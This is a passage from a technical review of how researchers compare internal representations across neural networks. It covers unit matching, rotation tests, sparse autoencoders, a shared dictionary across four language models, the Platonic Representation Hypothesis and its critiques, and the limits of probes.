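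A related experiment selected small groups of units from networks and from recordings of mouse retina and cortex. In the recordings, a random 5% of the neurons scored close to the maximum on RSA and CKA when compared with the full population. A high score therefore does not show that most units in two networks have counterparts, because a small fraction may be enough to produce it.

The Gromov–Wasserstein comparison does not test for shared axes either. It uses only the distances between units within each network, not which inputs the units respond to. In both toy networks, A and B, the two units' response profiles are a distance of 2 apart. Applied directly to these profiles, the measure would rate A and B as identical, although no unit in A has the same responses as any unit in B. Two networks with equally tight groups of digit specialists could likewise match even if the groups specialized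 in different digits. To find out whether the axes correspond, researchers have to compare the units' responses to the same inputs across the networks.

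## Comparisons of trained networks by unit and by learned feature

The most direct way to look for shared axes is to correlate every unit in one network with every unit in another over the same inputs. Researchers who did this found some nearly identical pairs and many units with no counterpart. Later studies compare features that a separate algorithm extracts from each network. These features often match better than the units do, but the algorithm may create some of the agreement.

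### Pairing units and groups of units

Li and colleagues matched units between their image networks one to one and also by semi-matching, which lets several units share a partner. In the first convolutional layer, the semi-matching correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. Average correlations were highest in the first of the five convolutional layers and lowest in the fourth. The two methods usually agreed on units that had a close counterpart. Where they disagreed, one-to-one matching often gave much lower correlations, which could happen if the two networks represent the same subspace with different numbers of units.

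Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so they repeated the matching with mutual information. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the particular axes within them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) tested for shared subspaces more systematically in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They counted two groups of units, one from each network, as a match if weighted sums of either group's responses could reproduce the responses of every unit in the other. With a tolerance of ε, each sum may miss at most a fraction ε² of the unit's squared responses, so ε = 0.5 requires it to capture at least 75%.

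Their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly removes any unit that the remaining units of the other network cannot reproduce. This leaves the largest possible match. A second algorithm looks for *simple matches*, which cannot be split into smaller ones. Toy networks A and C have two simple matches, each pairing one unit from each network. A and B have only one, which contains both units from each network.

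Wang and colleagues trained several VGG and ResNet image classifiers five times each. In most convolutional layers very few units belonged to any match, and in the deeper networks almost none did. Layers near the input and output sometimes matched better, but even there, small simple matches were rare. The researchers attributed the agreement near the output to the networks' accuracy, since two accurate classifiers must give similar answers.

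These results seem to conflict with the high similarity scores that other researchers report for the same kinds of network. One reason for the difference is that the criterion is all or nothing. A unit that the other network predicts just short of the required accuracy counts as unmatched, and removing it leaves fewer units to reproduce the others. Another reason is that Wang and colleagues mostly measured responses after the ReLU, where linear agreement is lower.

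### The rotation test

To find out whether native axes match better than arbitrary ones, *Soft Matching Distance* compares the matching score before and after a rotation of one network's activations. The researchers draw a random rotation Q and apply it gradually, computing

soft matching score of XQ^α and Y, with Q^α = exp(α log Q)

as α rises from 0, which is no rotation, to 1, which is the full rotation. Suppose we compare toy network A with a copy of itself and Q is a rotation by 45 degrees. The score falls from 1 to 0.92 halfway through and to 0.71 at the end. If we compare A with B instead, the score starts at 0.71, and rotating A by 45 degrees either raises it to 1 or lowers it to 0, depending on the direction. When two networks' axes have an arbitrary relation, a random rotation is as likely to improve the match as to worsen it.

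The possible drop is larger in wider layers. A random rotation of 1,000 uncorrelated units with equal variance spreads each axis over all the others, so each rotated unit would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with its best match among the original units.

The researchers applied the test to early and late convolutional layers of networks that recognize objects in small photographs. Two ResNet20 networks trained from different seeds matched best in their native axes, and the score fell gradually as the rotation increased. The same happened between two architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These two datasets differ more in their categories than in the kind of image they contain.

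The effect is visible in the weights of an image network's first layer. Many of the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer are edge detectors, but after a random rotation, hardly any of the resulting filters look like them.

These results are evidence that the axes aren't completely arbitrary, but they don't show that most units have a counterpart in another network. If a tenth of the units matched perfectly and the rest had arbitrary axes, rotation would still lower the score. *Soft Matching Distance* describes the axes of different networks as similar but not identical, which is compatible with the mixture of excellent and poor pairs that Li and colleagues found.

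The test may also pick up agreement that does not depend on learning. If two untrained layers have random incoming weights and far more ReLU units than input dimensions, the units' preferred directions cover the input space so densely that almost every unit closely matches one in the other layer. Rotating the responses after the ReLU would lower the score, because a mixture of rectified responses is usually not the response of any single ReLU unit. All the published comparisons use trained networks, so running the same rotations on untrained ones would be a useful control.

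The ReLU explains why native axes matter within one network, but the directions two networks learn for those axes must also depend on the task, the data and the training algorithm.

Khosla, Williams and colleagues continued this work in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024). In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) cite the 2024 paper as evidence that units have similar tuning across artificial networks and across brain recordings from different individuals.

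The evidence for transformers is more mixed. Yamins and Nayebi mention negative results for the residual stream of vision transformers, and de Varda and colleagues, who use the rotation test on language models, call the axes only "partially canonical". Results from convolutional networks therefore do not justify assuming that a particular coordinate of one language model has a counterpart in another.

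### Agreement before and after each nonlinearity

Whether two networks seem to agree also depends on whether researchers record their units before or after the nonlinearity. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an AlexNet-style network that differed in starting weights and training data order. They replaced its ReLUs with *softplus*, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU, and added noise to imitate neurons. They used ridge regression to predict one network's units from another's, fitting on 8,000 images and testing on 2,000.

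Before each nonlinearity, the two networks' activations were close to linear maps of each other. After the nonlinearity, linear regression predicted one network's activations from the other's only moderately well, especially in the middle layers. Agreement rose again before the next nonlinearity. Yamins and Nayebi's later proofs are named after this alternation, called "zippering".

Toy networks A and B show how a nonlinearity can have this effect. Before a ReLU, a linear map predicts each network perfectly from the other. After it, the best linear map has an R² of 0.75 from A to B and 0.67 from B to A, even when fitted and scored on the same four inputs. The R² between A and C stays at 1 because their units differ only in scale, which passes unchanged through a ReLU. A drop in linear agreement after a nonlinearity is therefore a sign that the map between the networks mixes units and that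 many native axes do not match one to one.

Thobani and colleagues used the same idea to build a better map. It inverts the softplus to recover one network's activations before the nonlinearity, applies a fitted linear map, and then applies the softplus again. This map predicted held-out responses recorded after the nonlinearity substantially better than linear regression did. A much more flexible map, a seven-layer network trained on a million images, did little better than the softplus-based map. Most of the apparent disagreement after the nonlinearity therefore comes from the softplus acting on different mixtures of the same signals.

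Soft matching predicted responses worst. This seems to conflict with Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, under which the units needed for the task must match if the networks agree linearly at two adjacent layers. The theorem covers ReLU networks, which may explain the apparent conflict. The linear agreement may also not be close enough for the guarantee to apply, or the task may need only a small share of the units.

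Thobani and colleagues judge each kind of map on *specificity* as well as prediction. Specificity measures whether a map makes corresponding layers look alike and other layers look different. For each layer of each network, they compute

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks and b is the average dissimilarity to all other layers. The score approaches 1 when corresponding layers are much more similar than the rest. For example, a map with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 scores 0.67. A stricter one with a = 0.7 and b = 0.9 scores only 0.22, because it finds little similarity even between corresponding layers.

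The map that accounts for the softplus had the highest specificity. Soft matching did worse than linear regression, and it sometimes gave neighbouring layers lower similarity scores than layers further apart. The seven-layer network was also less specific than the softplus map, because its flexibility made different layers look more alike. Thobani and colleagues conclude that a stricter measure is not necessarily better at telling representations apart.

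*Measuring the Measures* reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that soft matching separated families of vision models best. The two studies tested for different distinctions. Thobani and colleagues assume in their score that the same layer in two networks with different seeds should count as the same representation. If those layers use different native axes, soft matching correctly gives them a low score, and a linear map gets a better specificity score by ignoring the difference. The criterion is reasonable for identifying layers, but it cannot show whether networks share axes.

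Comparisons with brain scans show that the direction of the map matters too. *Soft Matching Distance* found that using linear regression to predict brain scans from four vision networks hardly distinguished the networks, whereas soft matching rated convolutional networks as more similar to an area involved in object recognition. Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison but also predicted the networks' units from the scans. Regression in both directions separated the networks more clearly than soft matching did. Regression had therefore failed earlier partly because it was used only to predict the brain from the networks, which cannot reveal features that a network has and the brain lacks.

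Thobani and colleagues suggest that the most accurate description may lie between single units and whole layers. They propose a map that accounts for the nonlinearity but allows mixing only within small groups of units. Li and colleagues' shared subspaces are consistent with this, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to identify these groups.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Units may fail to match because they are the wrong thing to compare. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a cat's ear. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction and letting these directions overlap. This works if few features are present at once, because overlapping features then rarely interfere. A single unit may then respond to parts of both cats and cars.

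Longon and colleagues point out that two networks could represent the same features but combine them differently in their units. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two units is the dot product of their normalized feature weights. A unit that represents one feature has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others. If one network has a unit that equally combines features 1 and 2 and a unit that equally combines 3 and 4, while another network does the same with 2 and 3 and with 4 and 5, the best-matched pairs of units have a correlation of 0.5.

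Longon and colleagues call these scores deflated. The scores are too low as measures of shared features, but 0.5 is the right figure for judging whether a finding about one unit applies to a unit in another network.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate the features. It expands a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called *latents*, sets most of them to zero, and reconstructs the original activations from the rest. In a common version, the reconstruction of an activation vector x is

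x̂ = W_dec TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)) + b

where TopK keeps the k largest latents, W_enc and W_dec are the encoder's and decoder's weights, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is an axis in the original activation space. There can be far more of these axes than units, so they cannot all be perpendicular.

Longon and colleagues prove that if two networks mix the same sparse features in a suitable way, and an algorithm recovers those features exactly, then the recovered features match perfectly. The proof assumes that the networks share their features, so it provides no evidence that they do.

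To test the idea, the researchers trained pairs of small autoencoders to represent 64 artificial features with 8, 16 or 32 units. Each feature was present in 10% of the examples. Networks with different seeds combined the features differently. When they compared units by their weights on the features that both networks represented, almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5.

They then trained a separate SAE on each network. With 16 or 32 units, soft-matching scores were much higher between the SAEs' latents than between the units. With 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all the features, the latents' score came close to 1. With 8 units, the latents scored lower than the units, probably because the two networks had selected different features to represent. This test is convincing because the researchers knew the true features and confirmed that the latents matched those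 features better than the units did.

They repeated the comparison on pairs of ResNet50 networks and pairs of ViT-B/16 networks, trained with different seeds to classify photographs. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, replacing units with latents raised the soft matching score at both a middle and a deep layer, with a larger increase at the deep one. For ResNet50, it raised the score at the deep layer but lowered it at the middle one.

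Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer of ResNet50 has less superposition, so errors in the SAEs outweigh the benefits. This is possible but cannot be checked, because nobody knows the true features of these networks. If a rise counts as successful separation and a fall counts as SAE error, no result can contradict the hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that the SAEs may also construct new representations.

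An SAE could raise agreement just because its latents are sparse and numerous. A control compared the trained latents of one network with the latents of a random, untrained SAE on the other. This helps rule out an effect of size and sparsity alone, but not agreement caused by similarities among the photographs. Training SAEs on two untrained networks would measure that agreement.

Linear regression gave different results. One network's latents usually predicted another network's units better than the first network's units did, but predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting units from units. The first result makes sense if latents represent separate features, because a linear map can combine them into whatever mixtures the other network uses. However, an SAE is nonlinear, so regression from latents is more flexible than regression from units, which may explain some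 of the improvement. The second result suggests that errors accumulate when both networks' activations go through an SAE.

Longon and colleagues note that networks in superposition could also converge on similar mixtures of features, in which case their native axes would match even though no single unit was interpretable. The rotation test's positive results are compatible with this possibility.

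### Dimensions that recur across vision models

Instead of searching for features in each activation space, Mahner and colleagues extracted their 50 dimensions from each vision model's similarity matrix. They used the layer before the output and 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. If S is a model's matrix of positive similarities, they look for a matrix W with no negative entries such that

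S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column of W is a dimension, with one number per image. If W could contain negative numbers, its columns would be arbitrary, because rotating W leaves WWᵀ unchanged. Most rotations produce negative entries, so banning them greatly restricts the choice of columns.

For every pair of models, the researchers matched dimensions one to one by the squared cosine between their columns. A dimension's *universality* is its average match with the other 161 models, relative to the shuffled baseline. The highest score was 0.54. As a second control, the researchers repeated the decomposition on the same model, and its dimensions matched with a median score of 0.84. The most universal dimensions therefore reached 64% of the agreement typical of repeated decompositions of the same model.

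The most universal dimensions were usually easy to interpret. People looked at the top images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged what the images had in common. They found no clear common property for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped images at least partly by meaning, such as animals or food. But less universal dimensions contributed just as much to a model's similarity matrix, so a large part of each model's geometry is not widely shared.

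Untrained networks scored near zero, but the choice of images could still favor dimensions that follow object categories, because the collection contains 12 pictures of each kind of object. The researchers repeated the analysis with another collection, which shows objects in cluttered scenes from unusual angles. The models ranked similarly by universality, with a correlation of 0.81.

They also argue that no single factor, such as architecture, training data or training objective, explains universality. The evidence for this is weaker because some comparisons involved very few models. Among ten self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, those trained with contrastive methods had dimensions that were more universal by 1.76 standard deviations, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The training task clearly mattered in another group of 25 networks with the same architecture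 and images. Their average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models, and was highest for tasks involving the meaning of a scene or object.

The study shows that many models group images in some of the same ways, which is evidence of shared geometry. However, these dimensions are not necessarily directions in activation space. A and B would have identical dimensions even though their units differ. The similarities are also a nonlinear function of the distances between activations, so there may be no linear probe that reproduces a dimension exactly.

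### One dictionary for four language models

Another problem with comparing separately trained SAEs is that their latents can differ considerably even when the training data is the same. Some of the disagreement between two networks may therefore come from the SAEs. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a single set of 32,768 latents for four language models at once. The models are versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with between one and two billion parameters.

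The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first find stretches of tokens that correspond to the same text in all four. They record each model's residual stream at the end of each stretch, about 85% of the way through its layers. Every model has its own encoder, which computes a list of latents a_m from its activations, and its own decoder. During half of the training, all four models jointly select the 128 latents with the highest values of

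Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖, summed over the four models

Dividing by the length of a_m keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of latents. During the other half, one randomly chosen model determines the latents used for all the models. The training loss penalizes errors in reconstructing each model's activations from its own latents and from every other model's latents.

The "shared dictionary" is a shared numbering of latents, with no vectors of its own. Latent 500, for instance, is one direction in Qwen3 and another in Llama, and training links the two. If one model's activations were an arbitrary rotation of another's, we could rotate its encoder and decoder to match and get exactly the same latents. We therefore cannot use SharedSAE to determine whether the models have the same native axes.

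Training also encourages much of the agreement that the method finds. Ognev and colleagues ask whether the models select the same latents, give them correlated values and associate them with the same meanings. Joint selection directly encourages the models to select the same latents, and reconstructing one model from another encourages correlated values. Only the agreement in meaning is not a direct target of training.

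As a control, each model selected its 128 latents separately. On average, all four models selected 59 of the same latents for the same piece of text. These shared latents explained 73% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 80% for all 128. The agreement therefore does not depend on forcing a joint selection at test time, although the encoders were still trained with joint selection.

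Another control used separate SAEs, whose latents the researchers paired afterwards by correlation. For each latent, they found the 50 places in the text where it was most active in each model. A typical SharedSAE latent had 31.5 of these places in common across all four models, compared with 13.5 for the separate SAEs. Correlations between the models' latent values were also 1.8 times as high with SharedSAE. Unrelated latents would have almost no places in common, so even the separate SAEs found real agreement. Joint training raised the overlap from 13.5 to 31.5, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that increase comes from revealing existing correspondences and how much from creating them.

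The most informative control removes the penalty for reconstructing one model from another. It used a smaller dataset, so its numbers are not comparable with those above.

| Result | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, relative to separate SAEs | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Variance explained in one model from another's latents | 60% | 4% |
| Correlation between models' latent values | 0.87 | 0.70 |
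| Most active places in common, out of 50 | 20 | 10 |

Each model's own reconstruction was almost equally good with and without the penalty. Closely linked latents can therefore describe the models, but much more loosely linked ones describe them about as well. Some agreement remained without the penalty, though joint selection still encouraged it.

The full version came close to separate SAEs in quality, explaining 96.6% as much variance on average when each model selected its latents alone. For all twelve ordered pairs, reconstructing one model's activations from another's latents also worked better than the best direct linear map between their activations. This second comparison favors SharedSAE, which had information about the target activations that a direct linear map lacks. The target model helped select the latents, and the researchers used the size of its activations to scale the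 result.

The researchers also tested the latents on a model that had no part in creating them. They trained SharedSAE on three of the four models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. Used alone, this encoder and decoder explained about 98% as much variance as a separate SAE, and the fourth model's latents agreed with the others' as closely as if it had been included in training from the start. The method also worked for models outside the original four, including one with a different kind of attention in most of its layers.

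This makes it less likely that the latents are an arbitrary compromise among the models that created them. But the new encoder is trained to use latents that the original models select, so training still encourages agreement. Each latent in the new encoder is essentially a linear readout followed by a ReLU. Its success shows that the new model contains the same information in a form that such readouts can extract, as we would expect if the models agree up to a linear map. The researchers recorded activations fairly close to the output and report that cross-model reconstruction differs at middle depth.

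The evidence about meaning is less circular. The researchers generated one description for each latent and measured how well it fitted the latent's activity in each model. Clarity scores correlated at 0.93 between models, so a description that fitted one model usually fitted the others. However, most latents did not get a good description. Only 10.6% of description-model pairs passed the threshold for clarity, a share similar to that of the separate SAEs.

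Agreement was weaker for the latents' effects on model output. Scores for whether a latent affects the output as its description implies had a correlation of only 0.37 between models, and a separate measure of each latent's effect had a correlation of 0.48. Matching latents in two models can therefore respond to the same text but affect the models' predictions differently.

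## Comparisons across model size and between vision and language

The networks compared so far mostly processed the same kind of input, either images or text. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues also covers models trained on different kinds of data. The hypothesis is that as models improve, learning from images and learning from text lead to the same statistical model of the reality that both represent. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall, with images and text as the shadows.

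### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues first used mutual nearest neighbours to compare 78 vision models on photographs of places. They grouped the models by how well they performed on other visual tasks. The strongest models had representations more similar to one another than the weaker ones did.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision models processed the images and the language models processed the captions, with each image and its caption treated as the same input. The paper used a mutual nearest-neighbour measure, which counts how many of an input's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting web text shared more neighbours with the vision models. CLIP models,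 which learn from images paired with text, scored higher than the other vision models, but their scores fell after further training on image classification alone.

The scores reached only 0.16, so even well-matched models agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

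### Why models might converge

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures towards a common representation. Fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to solve many tasks than for a model with only one task. If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which could stop large models from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

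A mathematical argument describes what the common representation might be. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. For a common type of training objective, the ideal solution satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The logarithm is their *pointwise mutual information*. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, it is log 4, or 1.39. Now suppose every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and that either is enough to identify the event. The probabilities are then the same for images and captions, so both models learn the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of the distances between representations, which must therefore match exactly.

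Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so they do not identify events in this way. Nor can a picture fully convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore expect the agreement between vision and language models to be limited by the information that images and text share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased this agreement.

### The trend after calibration

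Larger models usually have higher chance baselines, so Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibrated scores. They used the same 1,024 image–text pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision models, for 204 model pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' ranking by capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
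|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the 204 pairs, those with the vision model family DINOv2, because calibrating this measure takes a lot of computation. After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours. Calibration therefore weakened the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but not the evidence that it exists. With only 12 language models, it is hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.45 reflects a weak trend or none.

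Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They also argue that the exact distances between neighbours do not converge. Their evidence is that CKA with a radial basis function kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), gave a calibrated score of about zero at σ = 0.1.

That test may have been unlikely to detect agreement. If all representations have length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' procedure, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 0.77 apart, and the kernel gives them a similarity of about 10⁻¹³. Almost every off-diagonal entry in both models' kernel matrices is then effectively zero, which leaves very little to compare.

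Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question whether the global trend is really lost. Because chance CKA depends on a layer's effective dimensionality, the best score across all layer pairs and the threshold for that score may come from different pairs. Suppose two small models have a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while two larger ones have a best score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.13, so the larger models look less similar after calibration. In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign.

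This criticism does not explain the result for unbiased CKA. That score already averages zero by chance, so calibration should barely change it, yet its correlation with capability disappeared after calibration. The evidence on global convergence is therefore unsettled, but the trend in shared neighbours survives calibration.

### Separating scale from distance

CKA differs from mutual nearest neighbours in two ways: it is global rather than local, and it depends on how close inputs are, not only on which ones are close. In September 2026, You and colleagues argued that Gröger and colleagues had conflated these differences. To separate them, they needed a global measure that does not depend on distances.

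The comparison used each model's *minimum spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to keep adding the shortest link that joins two groups of inputs not yet connected. With 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. *Spanning-tree overlap* is the share of these links that appear in both models' trees, whatever their lengths.

After calibration, spanning-tree overlap generally increased with model size, as did mutual nearest neighbours. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the global structure connecting all the inputs.

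However, shared nearest neighbours are a simpler explanation for the high correlation. A spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. For example, if four inputs lie at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1, 5 to 6, and 1 to 5. Only the link from 1 to 5 does not join nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were nearest-neighbour links. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but there was no established trend with model size. Spanning-tree overlap therefore adds little evidence of global convergence.

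You and colleagues also tested whether the distances agree. They rescaled each model's distances and gave every shared neighbour or tree link a weight of

exp( −|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ )

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two models. The parameter τ controls how strict the comparison is. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained. For mutual nearest neighbours, it also shows the average rank correlation with model size within a model family.

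| Strictness | Score kept, neighbours | Score kept, spanning tree | Correlation with language-model size | Correlation with vision-model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| τ = 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The local and global scores fell at almost the same rate. You et al. therefore draw the main division between relations, which converge, and distances, which converge much less. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

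The fall in the scores is weaker evidence of a mismatch in distances than it looks. The scores would fall by about this much if the distances to shared neighbours typically differed by somewhat less than 20%, which is a moderate mismatch. But this figure does not show that the distances agree either, because the distances from inputs to their nearest neighbours may vary so little that unrelated models would match as closely. Shuffling the inputs does not test for this, since it leaves few shared neighbours whose distances could be compared.

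The correlations with size are more informative, at least at moderate settings. At τ = 0.1, the correlation with language-model size fell by more than half, while the correlation with vision-model size hardly changed. The strictest setting shows little either way because so little of the score remains. If two models share 15% of their neighbours, they have about 1,500 shared neighbours in total, and keeping 0.08% of the score is equivalent to keeping a single exact match.

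Models can agree on neighbours but not on distances for a simple reason. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive training objectives applied to the same idealized data. As the amount of data grows, one model learns squared distances D, while the other learns

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant in the model of the data. With t = 0.1, squared distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 2 become 1.26, 1.73 and 2.00. Their order is the same, so the two models have identical neighbours and spanning trees, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they have. In this case, both models have learned the same relationships and merely express them on different scales. The proof covers only a small theoretical model, and experiments on trained networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions.

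### Agreement in larger collections

An input's nearest neighbours tend to be more similar to it when there are more inputs to choose from. With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and they may have little in common with the input beyond a broad category. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million.

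A vision model and a language model can have different nearest neighbours for the same item, even when both neighbours are sensible matches. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a photograph of a car may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose.

Shi and colleagues point out that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap remained stable. But the stricter test does not fully explain the loss of fine-grained agreement, because pairs of models that process the same kind of input kept their overlap as the collection grew. The loss therefore seems specific to comparisons between images and text.

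Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. On this view, the "local" agreement that survives calibration is coarse. They also found that the trend towards greater agreement with better language models was much weaker in a collection of a million items, and that it levelled off for recent models even in the original test.

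Some of the disagreement may come from the captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats each caption as a noisy observation of a scene. Noise weakens the measured relationship between two variables, so a model that is sensitive to a caption's wording can get a low score even if it represents the scene well. Correcting for this noise in two datasets changed the ranking of the models and the interpretation of the trends with size. However, Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement, so caption noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

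### Rival explanations of the agreement

Even if larger models share more neighbours, this does not show that they are converging on a model of reality. The ideal solution in Huh and colleagues' argument depends only on how often observations occur together in the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure but argues that a co-occurrence statistic is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. It also criticizes the assumption that each observation identifies exactly one event. *Reality and Practice* reinterprets the same mathematics, arguing that images and text are linked through what people do and that models converge on current human practice. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

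Overlapping training data could produce the same trend. People photograph the things they write about and sort them into the categories their language provides. If larger models fit these shared patterns better, they will become more alike even if the patterns reflect human interests rather than the world itself. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often design AI systems to imitate human reasoning and to suit the available hardware.

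Measured alignment also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment on their own, because representations depend on both the model and the data it processes. Two models' representations can easily align when the images come from clearly different categories.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general alternative. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that matters to an organism and that it can perceive. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, training data and objective. Under this hypothesis, two systems share representations to the extent that they face the same constraints, and there is no single best representation for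 all systems to approach.

The two hypotheses differ most in how they explain why systems represent things differently. The remaining differences should be errors that shrink as models improve if all good models approach one optimum, but systematic and useful if representations depend on each system's constraints. Bosch and colleagues cite differences between species, between people, and between people and networks, such as many vision models' reliance on texture where people rely on shape. These examples show systematic differences among current systems, but they do not rule out convergence among much more capable models trained on much broader data. Bosch and colleagues consider that unlikely, arguing that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not have human representations.

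Existing comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations because most of the models are convolutional networks or transformers trained on human photographs and text. Bosch and colleagues propose testing models with more varied architectures, objectives and data, including smell and echolocation. If such models still converged as they grew, shared human data would be unlikely to explain the convergence. Mahner and colleagues found that the training task affected how widely vision models' dimensions recurred, even when the architecture and images were the same, which suggests that constraints play some role.

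### Why shared neighbours do not imply shared axes

Even in the ideal case of Huh and colleagues' argument, two models are only guaranteed to have the same distances between inputs, so their native axes could still differ by a rotation, as in toy networks A and B.

Two networks can agree completely on nearest neighbours without sharing an axis. Suppose 101 images differ only in brightness, in equal steps. One network places them along a straight line, and another places them around 300 degrees of a circle. Each image has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, so the score is 1, the maximum. Brightness increases steadily along an axis in the first network but not along any axis in the second, because an arc longer than a half circle reverses somewhere along every direction. No linear map from the second network can therefore reproduce the first exactly.

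This difference would matter for transferring a steering direction between the networks. In the first network, adding the same vector always moves an image's representation towards those of brighter images, but in the second, a vector that points towards brighter images at one place on the arc points towards darker ones at another. The overlap between real vision and language models is also far from perfect, so it limits how their axes could be related even less.

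## Transferring probes, steering directions and layers between models

In transfer experiments, researchers move probes, steering directions or blocks of layers from one model into another. This can show whether the second model uses what it receives, which similarity scores don't measure.

### Why two accurate probes need not share an axis

If separately trained linear probes for sentiment are each 95% accurate in two different language models, both models contain linearly decodable information that predicts the labels. This does not show that the two probes' directions correspond, because each probe was fitted only to its own model. It also may not show that both models represent sentiment, because a probe can rely on other information that correlates with the labels.

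One reason is that a probe can memorize labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced *control tasks* to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, a control task gives each word a random tag, so "dog" might always have tag 17 and "run" always tag 4. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe is 97% accurate on real tags and 95% accurate on random ones, its selectivity is only 2 percentage points, and the 97% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

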